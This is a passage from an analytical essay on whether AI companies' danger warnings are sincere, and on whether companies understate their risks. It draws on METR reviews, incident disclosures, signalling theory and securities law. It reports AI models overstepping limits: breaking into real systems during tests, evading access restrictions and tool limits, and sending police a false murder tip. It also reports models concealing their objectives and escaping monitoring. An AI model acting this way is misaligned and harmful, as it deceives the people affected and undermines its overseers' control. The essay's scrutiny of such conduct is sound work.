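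This is a problem for Alexander's wording more than for his conclusion. Amodei plainly took the subject seriously in 2013, when he had nothing to sell. But his alarm has grown since then, and so has his stake in the industry. He may be more alarmed because he has watched the technology improve, or partly because of his position, and the 2013 conversation doesn't show which.

Amodei's later record is stronger evidence that the warnings are sincere. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped they could learn to cooperate. The same year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise on policy. In a *New Yorker* article that Alexander quotes, Hedley recalls proposing a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body something like NATO. Greg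 Brockman, OpenAI's president, reportedly kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win.

Amodei makes a similar request in his recent essay on pacing the frontier, which Alexander reads as a call for companies to coordinate to slow AI progress. So Amodei has wanted roughly the same thing for nine years, and he first argued for it inside a company where, by Hedley's account, at least one senior colleague saw no commercial use in it. Someone who had invented the worry for the 2026 share listing would not have argued for this so many years earlier. But this is one man's history, and it is weak evidence about executives who joined after the industry began attracting large investments.

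### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon was 27 when he left Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. In the posts announcing his resignation, he wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press to sound sensible, and that he heard the same people express fear in private.

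Coxon describes people at work who were more frightened in private than in public. If they were performing for investors, they would sound more frightened in public. Axios reporters, who had been talking to dozens of people inside the companies for months, also found them increasingly "spooked". However, outsiders cannot check what Coxon heard at work, and an employee talking to a reporter is not really speaking in private.

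Coxon also gave up shares in Anthropic by leaving. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that employees must stay six months before they can keep their shares, and he left after four. He said he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Alexander guesses that the shares would have been worth millions. Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI, so he could profit if warnings raise the value of AI companies in general. That motive seems unlikely, however, because the same posts accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, took a similar risk when he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Alexander writes that this could have cost him $2 million in equity.

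Coxon's accusations were narrower than most headlines suggested. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, not fake. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would have to, because a company under pressure to race ends up skipping oversight steps. He also described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which helps people justify pressing ahead.

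Coxon is therefore a good witness to what his colleagues believe and the mood they work in, but he did not reveal any test result or incident that the companies had hidden. Axios urged members of Congress to pay attention, but called the insiders' warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". A reporter for Fortune (2026) complained that such posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to do.

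*I Agree With Jacob*, a post by the programming blogger paddo (2026), reports that Amodei responded, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and then published a plan to keep building. The post concludes that the two men never disagreed about the facts, which seems right if Amodei meant what he said. Coxon left the industry, while Amodei wants the companies to slow down together and keeps his own going in the meantime. That position is consistent for someone who believes competitors would carry on without him, but it also suits someone who doesn't want to stop.

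### Whether a plot would make business sense

The political reaction to Coxon's posts illustrates why Alexander calls the supposed plot dumb. A company that wanted mild rules that suited it would be taking a huge risk by provoking such a reaction. Axios reported that within two days Representative Ted Lieu had renewed his push for an AI "kill switch". Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a moratorium on data centres and a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), was arranging a briefing for other senators. Ted Cruz, normally one of the loudest supporters of racing China, said that guardrails were needed. According to the same report, the laboratories most feared that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the election.

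Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups are spreading the idea that concern about AI safety is a "psyop", perhaps run for Big Tech, because they want the technology left unregulated. He concedes that well-funded groups promote the warnings too. If he is right, many people with money in AI believe that alarm is bad for them. But they may not be the people who issue the warnings, and a warning can help one firm even if it hurts the industry as a whole.

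Amodei's view of public opinion weakens this argument. In remarks from August 2026, reproduced in Willison (2026), he agreed that the public views AI negatively but denied that warnings were the main cause. He blamed a "crisis of trust" that goes back decades, in which ordinary people suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". If that is true, warnings lose the companies less goodwill than their critics in the industry suppose, and using them as publicity would be less foolish than Alexander thinks.

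Even if warnings would be a bad publicity strategy, that is only weak evidence that no company uses them that way, because companies often pursue bad strategies. The argument also applies only to deliberate strategies, so it doesn't rule out the milder suggestion that honest warnings happen to bring in money and attention.

### Sincere beliefs that suit the company

Sincere people are often wrong. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, his response to Coxon's resignation, the computer scientist Cal Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was only months away from runaway self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself more capable at an increasing rate. The forecast was wrong even if nobody lied. Alexander's arguments, if they succeed, rule out deceit, but they don't establish how large the danger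 is.

A company can also end up with employees who sincerely hold beliefs that suit it. It attracts people who expect AI to be powerful, while those who think nobody should build it stay away or, like Coxon, leave. The people who remain tend to believe that AI is dangerous and that they should be the ones to build it. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising very capable models, wrote in support of Coxon that senior employees are generally more concerned than junior ones. This may be because they know more, or because the company promotes the people most committed to its mission. Finding out would require following the same employees over several years.

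Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is bothered by the argument that companies should build powerful AI because it is dangerous. Alexander has defended what he calls "plan C", in which the more careful companies develop dangerous AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it at the last moment before less careful rivals catch up. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) grants that this sounds wise and well-intentioned, but he thinks it amounts to the same thing as the openly domineering argument that powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, and so we should get there first. Because that conclusion justifies what an AI company is already doing, it deserves more suspicion than the premise that AI is dangerous.

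Former staff, whom Alexander counts as independent of the companies, present a similar problem because they keep the outlook they had there. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a safety nonprofit. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that in September 2026 he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. But in the 2017 podcast that Alexander quotes, Amodei says that OpenAI's safety team so far consists of himself and Christiano, with whom he had also written a paper. Continued agreement between two people who developed their ideas together is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers. MIRI likewise introduced Amodei, Karnofsky and Steinhardt as members of the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and took an early interest in the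 dangers of AI.

But this shared background can't explain everyone's concern. Hinton and Bengio had long careers in mainstream AI research before they raised the alarm. The survey respondents who could hardly remember thinking about the subject had presumably not absorbed the outlook of a small movement. Selection also affects sceptics. An investor who expected AI to end the world would be less likely to put money into it, so the investors one hears from will mostly be optimistic. Dismissing beliefs because of selection would therefore rule out almost everyone in the debate.

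Many people outside the companies believe that AI could be catastrophic. The belief that a particular company should keep building it has much less outside support, and insiders' salaries depend on that second belief. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Amodei could endorse slowing down, provided his competitors did too.

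## The view that companies understate the risks

Some critics think the companies' descriptions of their own models and procedures are too reassuring. They accuse the companies of safety-washing, or presenting a product or company as safer than the evidence shows. The term comes from greenwashing, the practice of exaggerating how environmentally friendly a product is. By contrast, people who see the warnings as publicity and people who see them as sincere mostly agree that the companies sound alarmed.

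A company can safety-wash without lying, by giving a true figure but leaving out how uncertain it is, or by publishing careful tests but drawing a conclusion they don't support. To detect this, an outsider needs something to compare with the public statement, such as a private version of the same document or a later correction, so safety-washing is harder to detect at a company that publishes less. Most available comparisons concern Anthropic, partly because it publishes long reports on its risks and has shown fuller versions to outsiders.

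### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report assessing the dangers its own models pose. Part of the August 2026 report covered how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This matters for safety because models that help build their successors could leave less time to test each one. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its main software. Anthropic also wrote that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

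*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with a less definite private version that METR saw. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and thought it would have been more informative to report a factor of about two than to say it was under two.

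This small difference matters mainly because Anthropic's safety framework includes an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models.

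Anthropic's public sentence matched its best estimate, so it was not false. But it left out the company's doubt about a question on which a small error could change the answer. Including that doubt would have made the finding more alarming, unlike the qualifications that staff dropped at Larkfield, which would have made a finding less alarming. The financial news site Benzinga still presented the report as a company raising concerns, based on a passage that a specialist evaluator considered too mild.

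### Low risk, weakly argued

METR (2026) had already criticised the equivalent section of Anthropic's February risk report. In that report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or its less capable models causing a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey of how people used Opus 4.6. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Earlier METR research had shown how difficult it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

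METR's more basic objection was that the argument left out what might happen before full automation. A model that cannot replace a research team could still make the team much faster, which could also contribute to a catastrophe. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

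In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined a different part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) says the reviewers doubted the method but agreed that the risk was low.

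METR has therefore agreed three times with Anthropic's overall verdict, which is evidence against the idea that the company was hiding an imminent disaster. The weak arguments still matter, because if a survey would have given the same reassuring answer about a dangerous model, a company that relies on it will be right only as long as its models happen to be safe. Readers of the February report had no way to tell that there was better evidence elsewhere.

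Published tests can also mislead if they describe conditions that differ from those in which a model runs. Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, made this complaint at a briefing in September 2026, according to Gioino's (2026) Fortune article, *'We can't trust them completely'*. Chan said that laboratories often run models internally without key safeguards and before much safety testing. He thought recent incidents suggested that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent the settings in which the model has been used. OpenAI has acknowledged that it deliberately left its safeguards off for the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and that its monitoring missed what the agents were doing.

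Testers have good reason to switch off safeguards in a hacking test, because refusals would hide what the model can do. But the company then has to rely on the test environment to contain the model. A system card for the safeguarded product gives the public little information about the risk from the unprotected version that employees were running, perhaps months earlier. Chan is not hostile to the companies, and had just written a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder, among others.

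### When the first account was too mild

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems during hacking tests, which a faulty set-up had left connected to the internet. The company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, and wrote that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. It also told Congress in a letter that the faulty set-up explained the incidents better than any "misaligned goals". Nathan Calvin, a critic who investigates AI companies, says Anthropic later walked that statement back, in a list of complaints that Mowshowitz reproduces.

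In September, Anthropic published a much more critical assessment. It now thought that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. When the researchers reran parts of the most worrying case with stronger signs that the target was real, the model's behaviour changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said, and that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

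The first search had also missed an incident. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts for the July disclosure and found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside investigator, it found another batch involving internet access. That batch contained a fourth incident, a break-in from January that had gone unnoticed until then. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

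Anthropic blames the shortcomings of the July account on its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. That is a reasonable priority, because the affected organisations needed to know. But Anthropic could have said that it didn't yet know why the model behaved as it did. Instead, it attributed the behaviour more to the test's configuration than to the model, and repeated that explanation to the legislators who might regulate the company.

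A month later, Anthropic disclosed a different group of incidents. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Claude also got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins.

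In one of them, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was told to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions forbade logging in, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out filling in forms. The model reached a page about an unsolved murder and wrote to the police that it "may have information regarding this case". It claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, but Anthropic noted that the page contained no description of the killer.

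The police learned of the false tip only when Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, more than eleven weeks after Claude submitted it, going by the dates in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

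"Minimal" is a fair description of the consequences, since no detective followed a false lead. But the tip did no harm because it ended up as spam, which Anthropic did not control. The eleven weeks reveal more than the outcome about how well Anthropic supervises its models. If monitoring missed the tip for most of that time, the company had an oversight problem. If staff found it early and waited, the company was slow to be candid, which is closer to what critics mean by safety-washing. Anthropic's response suggests that monitoring was at least part of the problem. It took the considerable step, for incidents with minimal impact, of turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

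### Scoring companies on their promises

Individual cases may be unrepresentative, so some researchers have compared many companies at once. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary promises to the White House, including to test their models for dangers and report the models' limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company got a point if the researchers judged that its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator required. They counted only information available by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports.

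The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, did worst with 13%. Companies scored lowest on their promise to secure model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

The scores measure how much of a promise the public can verify, so a zero does not prove that a company broke its word. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have good security and avoid describing it publicly, and that the promise hardly applies to some of the companies because they mostly do not develop models. A company can also improve its score by publishing better documents, so the scores are limited evidence about safety-washing. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, took the top six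 places.

Safety frameworks score lower than the White House promises, though against a more demanding standard. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies, with results ranging from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere. A company that matched the best of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores are not due only to impossible criteria. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young industry.

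Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, which would allow standards to fall across the whole industry. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. A vague framework becomes safety-washing when a company presents it as proof that it has the risks under control. Vagueness alone isn't deceptive, since a company may not yet know what it should promise.

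### The Center for AI Safety's statement

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organised the 2023 open letter on extinction, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported on it in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). According to the statement, Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the company's February 2026 decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to the centre's newsletter.

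The signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, so they can't have shared one view of the danger. An accelerationist might sign because Anthropic's talk of safety seems hypocritical, and a safety researcher because the company's precautions seem inadequate. The number of signatories is therefore weak evidence about any particular risk. The charge is easier to assess because it rests on public conduct. Anthropic did give up a commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable, so a customer or investor who still expects it to do so is relying on outdated information.

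Dario Amodei had defended that change in October, in a long public reply to Calvin. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei considered the new policy necessary for flexibility. He also described Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a company raises the standard for others by showing that responsible development is possible. He argued that this works much better if the company is at the frontier. That explains why Anthropic would keep racing while warning about the race, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the company is unsafe, because having good reasons to take a risk doesn't remove the risk.

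### What the companies can say in their defence

Much of the case against Anthropic comes from the company's own disclosures. It announced the July break-ins, corrected its own account of them and informed the Philadelphia police, who had not noticed the tip. It also admitted in the August report that for 11 months it had run contractors' conversations with Claude without its bioweapon classifiers, the filters meant to catch requests for help with such weapons. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, adds that the same report downgraded a verdict Anthropic had reached in February.

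In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was grateful that Anthropic shared alarming information it "did not have to disclose", and he was moderately reassured. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, but had not expected the company to reveal them all. His reassurance depends on the assumption that Anthropic is not "silently omitting the worst of it", which readers of a public report cannot check.

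Critics who judge companies by their published mishaps can end up punishing candour. Suppose one AI company, Larkfield, publishes ten mishaps and a competitor publishes none. Larkfield will supply nearly all the examples in articles about careless AI companies, even though the competitor may have had twenty. To compare the two, an outsider would have to know how hard each had looked for mishaps. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts at least shows a serious effort to look.

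Companies also have reasons to withhold details. Anthropic did not name the organisations affected by the October incidents because naming them could have exposed weaknesses in their systems, and because they had asked not to be named. When it redacted evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said the information could help other developers go faster. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

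The concern about helping rivals is a serious one for anyone worried about a race to build more powerful AI, even though it is convenient for Anthropic. It justifies leaving out details, such as a training method or the name of a vulnerable website, but not making the rest of a statement more reassuring. Anthropic could have written in August that the speed-up was about twofold, and might be more, without helping any competitor.

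### Loud about the future, quiet about the present

A company can overstate the danger of future AI while understating its own current failings. Its chief executive might tell a conference that AI could shut down a country's power grid within three years. The same week, the company might describe its current model's deletion of a customer's files as an isolated configuration error. The forecast makes the company's technology seem powerful, while the deletion suggests that the company cannot control what it sells.

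The two statements also support each other. If the technology will be extremely dangerous, it matters who builds it, and a company with few visible failures looks like a good choice. A company that was as frank about its own failures as about the technology's dangers would have to admit that it had let its model send the police a false murder tip, which would weaken its claim to be a careful developer.

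A company can understate risks in its incident reports without anyone planning it. Executives write essays about the coming decade, where bold claims attract readers. Engineers and lawyers write the incident reports, and engineers look first for a fault they can fix. A misconfigured server is much easier to fix than a model that explains away evidence. Honest people could have written the July account if they stopped at the first explanation that worked.

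Honest first estimates should turn out too alarming about as often as too mild, so corrections that mostly go one way suggest a slant. In 2026, Anthropic mostly corrected estimates that had been too mild. It came to view the July incidents as more serious, raised their number from three to four, and downgraded the February verdict. This is a small sample, and two of the corrections concern the same set of incidents. Critics also look harder for risks that a company played down, and a company that finds it exaggerated a mishap has little reason to announce it. Still, the pattern gives some reason to treat Anthropic's first description of its own failure as a low estimate of how serious it was.

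## What companies gain and lose by warning, and when a warning is evidence

A company that describes its own model as dangerous has money at stake, whether it exaggerates the danger or plays it down. Its warning can still be informative, just as buyers learn something from a used-car seller who wants to make a sale. How much people learn in either case depends on whether the speaker would have said the same thing if it were false. Economists worked out much of the theory in the 1970s and early 1980s, using job applicants and salesmen as examples.

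### How far a warning should change a reader's mind

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, announces that its new model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. The numbers in this example are also invented. Before the announcement, a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the claim is true. The reader also thinks there is a 90% chance that Larkfield would announce it if it were true and a 60% chance if it were false, since testers make mistakes and communications staff like strong headlines.

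Out of 1,000 such situations, the claim would be true in 300, and Larkfield would announce it in 270 of those. It would be false in the other 700, and Larkfield would announce it in 420 of those. Of the 690 announcements, 270 would be true, or 39%. The warning should therefore raise the reader's belief from 30% to 39%.

An outside evaluator now tries the model on a different network. The reader expects the model to pass 80% of the time if the claim is true and 5% of the time if it is false, so a pass is 16 times as likely if the claim is true. The model would pass in 216 of the 270 true cases and 21 of the 420 false ones, so a pass raises the reader's belief in the claim to 91%. Without the announcement, a pass would have raised it to 87%. If the model failed, the reader's belief would fall to 12%.

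The announcement is weak evidence because Larkfield would be only somewhat more likely to make it if the claim were true (0.9) than if it were false (0.6). If Larkfield would announce a false claim only one time in ten, the reader's estimate should rise to 79%. If the probability of an announcement were 0.9 whether or not the claim was true, the estimate should stay at 30%. Critics who object that a company "would say that anyway" are in effect arguing for this last case. If they are right, the reader should ignore the warning, but should not treat it as evidence against the danger.

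Silence from Larkfield would have changed the reader's belief more than the announcement did, lowering it to about 10%, because the company usually announces such things. Ten newspapers repeating the announcement would add no evidence, since they would have repeated a false announcement too. A reader who wrongly counted each story as separate evidence, as strong as the announcement, would end up at 96%.

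The reader has to guess these probabilities for a real company. Economic theory can help by showing what makes a company less likely to issue a false warning.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models a well-informed sender who sends a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in.

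A simple version shows why. Suppose the danger from Larkfield's model is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, and the public reacts as strongly as it thinks the danger deserves. Larkfield wants a reaction 10 points stronger than the danger deserves, because some fear attracts investors. If it reported an exact figure, it would have a reason to add 10. The public would learn to subtract 10, and Larkfield would then add more.

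Larkfield can credibly convey at most whether the danger is below or above 30. The public takes "low" to mean 15 on average and "high" to mean 65. If the true figure is exactly 30, Larkfield wants a reaction of 40, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by choosing one word over the other. If it wanted a reaction 25 or more points stronger than the danger warranted, the public could learn nothing from its words.

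In this example "high" covers more than twice as wide a range as "low", so a warning is less precise than a reassurance. If the company wanted to seem safe, the reassurance would be less precise. A real developer speaks at once to investors, customers and regulators, who don't all react to danger in the same way, so it isn't obvious in advance whether its statements will lean toward warning or reassurance.

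Statements are more informative when the speaker and listener share interests. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 4 Cheap Talk* explains that statements made at no expense can convey everything when both sides want the same outcome, but nothing when one side's gain is the other's loss. Crawford and Sobel show that the receiver generally does better as the sender's preferences become more similar to their own. When a developer privately tells a software maker about a flaw, both want it repaired, so the software maker has good reason to listen. The developer's interests differ more from those of someone deciding whether to buy its shares.

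A company usually risks little by making undated forecasts, using phrases like "unprecedented risk", or promising to withhold a future model or to pause if things become dangerous, so these statements are weak evidence. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitment to pause shows how little such a promise may bind a company.

### Costly signals

Withholding a model or pausing training is different because it can cost a company a lot, but expense alone does not make an act convincing. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains what else is needed, using the example of employers who can see an applicant's education but not their ability.

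In a version of Spence's example, able workers produce 2 units and less able workers produce 1. Education teaches nothing useful, and a year of it takes effort worth 1 unit for less able workers but only half a unit for able workers. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a year and a half of education and 1 to everyone else. An able worker who studies for a year and a half is left with 1.25 after subtracting the effort, which is better than the 1 they would get without studying. A less able worker would be left with only 0.5, so they don't study. Education reveals ability because it takes more effort for less able workers. If it took the same effort for everyone, either both groups would study or neither would.

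An act is therefore a costly signal of danger only if it costs a company more when its claim is false. Suppose Larkfield could earn $200 million by selling its model over the next six months. If the model is harmless, withholding it costs $200 million. If the model is dangerous, selling it would also lead to perhaps $150 million in lawsuits, repairs and lost customers, so withholding it costs only $50 million. An outsider who sees Larkfield withhold the model can reasonably conclude that it is more likely to be dangerous.

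This reasoning fails if withholding the model brings other benefits or costs the company little. If exclusivity attracts $250 million in new investment, Larkfield gains by holding back even a harmless model. If Larkfield lacks the computers to serve more customers, it loses little revenue by holding the model back, whether or not the model is harmful. Outsiders should therefore find out how much a restriction costs the company before treating it as evidence.

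A pause in training has similar weaknesses as evidence. It helps competitors catch up whether or not the danger is real, but a worried company has more reason to accept the delay because it hopes to avoid an accident. A short pause sacrifices so little that an unworried company could copy it. When the Associated Press asked in September 2026 what the companies gained from their warnings, an OpenAI spokesperson mentioned the company's recent pause. According to the same report, carried by ABC News, OpenAI representatives had also discussed pausing development with other companies, including Anthropic and Google. A joint pause might reduce the danger more than a pause by one company, but it is weaker evidence of what each company believes, because none of them would fall behind.

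### What silence reveals

Sometimes a company can withhold information but cannot easily lie, because others could check its claims. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a salesman who can report or conceal each of several pieces of data about a product but cannot falsify any. If the buyer can tell when something is missing, the salesman reveals everything that matters. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

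Suppose five developers run the same safety test, and everyone knows they did. Their models disobey instructions in 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of runs. If all five stay silent, customers assume the average, 3%. The companies at 1% and 2% publish because their results are better than that. Customers now expect 4% from the remaining three, so the company at 3% publishes too, and then the company at 4%. Only the company at 5% stays silent, and customers can work out its result.

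A company can therefore serve its own interest by publishing an embarrassing test result. The company at 4% does so to avoid being mistaken for the company at 5%, though its result is still true and useful. Readers can usually believe an embarrassing result that isn't also impressive, since a company gains little by inventing one, but they have more reason to wonder what the company left out.

The argument depends on a strong assumption, which Milgrom states, that the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." But outsiders rarely know which tests an AI company ran. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that a seller whose tests sometimes give no clear answer announces high quality and stays silent about low quality, and that buyers can't distinguish this silence from an inconclusive test. Short deadlines and faulty set-ups make many AI test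 results inconclusive, so a silent company can often give an innocent explanation.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Readers can sensibly make the same assumption about a blog post that gives three results from a long system card. But which results are favourable depends on the audience. A high score on a hacking test might impress an investor but alarm a regulator, so a missing score can mean that the model did badly or that it did worryingly well.

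A disclosure rule can make silence easier to interpret. SB 53 requires companies to describe the kind of material they black out, so readers at least know that something is missing, as Milgrom's argument requires.

### False statements to investors

According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theories assume either that people can lie without consequences or that they cannot lie at all, and real situations fall in between. AI companies that lie risk legal penalties, among other consequences. Securities law became more important for Anthropic in 2026, when it prepared for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public.

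US law restricts how a company may promote its shares before it files publicly, and these limits began to affect what Anthropic could say months before the sale. In June 2026, Anthropic announced in a short notice that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. It named the rule that permitted the notice and stated that the notice was not an offer to sell securities. Anthropic did not file publicly until 26 October, so using a danger claim in September to increase demand for the shares would have been legally risky, although companies may continue their ordinary public communications.

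Anthropic's IPO filing had to list anything that might hurt the investment. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing of more than 250 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the section at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. The quantum computing company Quantinuum came second with 50,400 words, so a company can write a very long risk section without claiming that its product threatens humanity.

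Anthropic did mention that threat, writing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledging that people inside the company shared this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline as a result. It warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

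Before the filing appeared, The State of AI, a small news site, had argued that securities law was poorly suited to such warnings because it is based on the assumption that the worst outcome is financial. The site expected Anthropic to describe catastrophe in more familiar business terms. Anthropic did some of this too. Ortutay quotes a passage that lists the consequences of inadequate safety measures as "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm".

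People who buy shares in an offering can sue under the Securities Act of 1933 if the registration statement contains an untrue statement of a material fact, or omits a fact needed to keep the rest from being misleading. They do not have to prove the company intended to deceive. Congress later gave public companies some protection for forecasts that come with suitable warnings, but excluded initial public offerings. The general ban on securities fraud also covers interviews and blog posts, but investors suing under it must prove intent or recklessness.

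Opinions are harder to challenge. In the 2015 Omnicare case, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead investors if the company omits important facts about the basis for it. A sentence such as "we believe advanced AI could threaten humanity" is therefore risky mainly if the company does not believe it or knows of something that undermines it.

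Under these rules, a company is more likely to be punished for leaving out a risk than for listing one too many. Lawyers therefore have good reason to include remote dangers, and listing extinction as a risk factor is only weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders expect. Specific facts are more informative. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet over filings that described security failures as only a possibility when the company had allegedly already found one. That ruling gave Anthropic a strong reason to disclose incidents that had already occurred. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the filing described models that had escaped testing and revealed an open inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission.

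### California's ban on misleading statements

Securities law protects investors, while SB 53 is meant to protect the public. Its ban on misleading statements covers both catastrophic risks and how a developer manages them, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2025). Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

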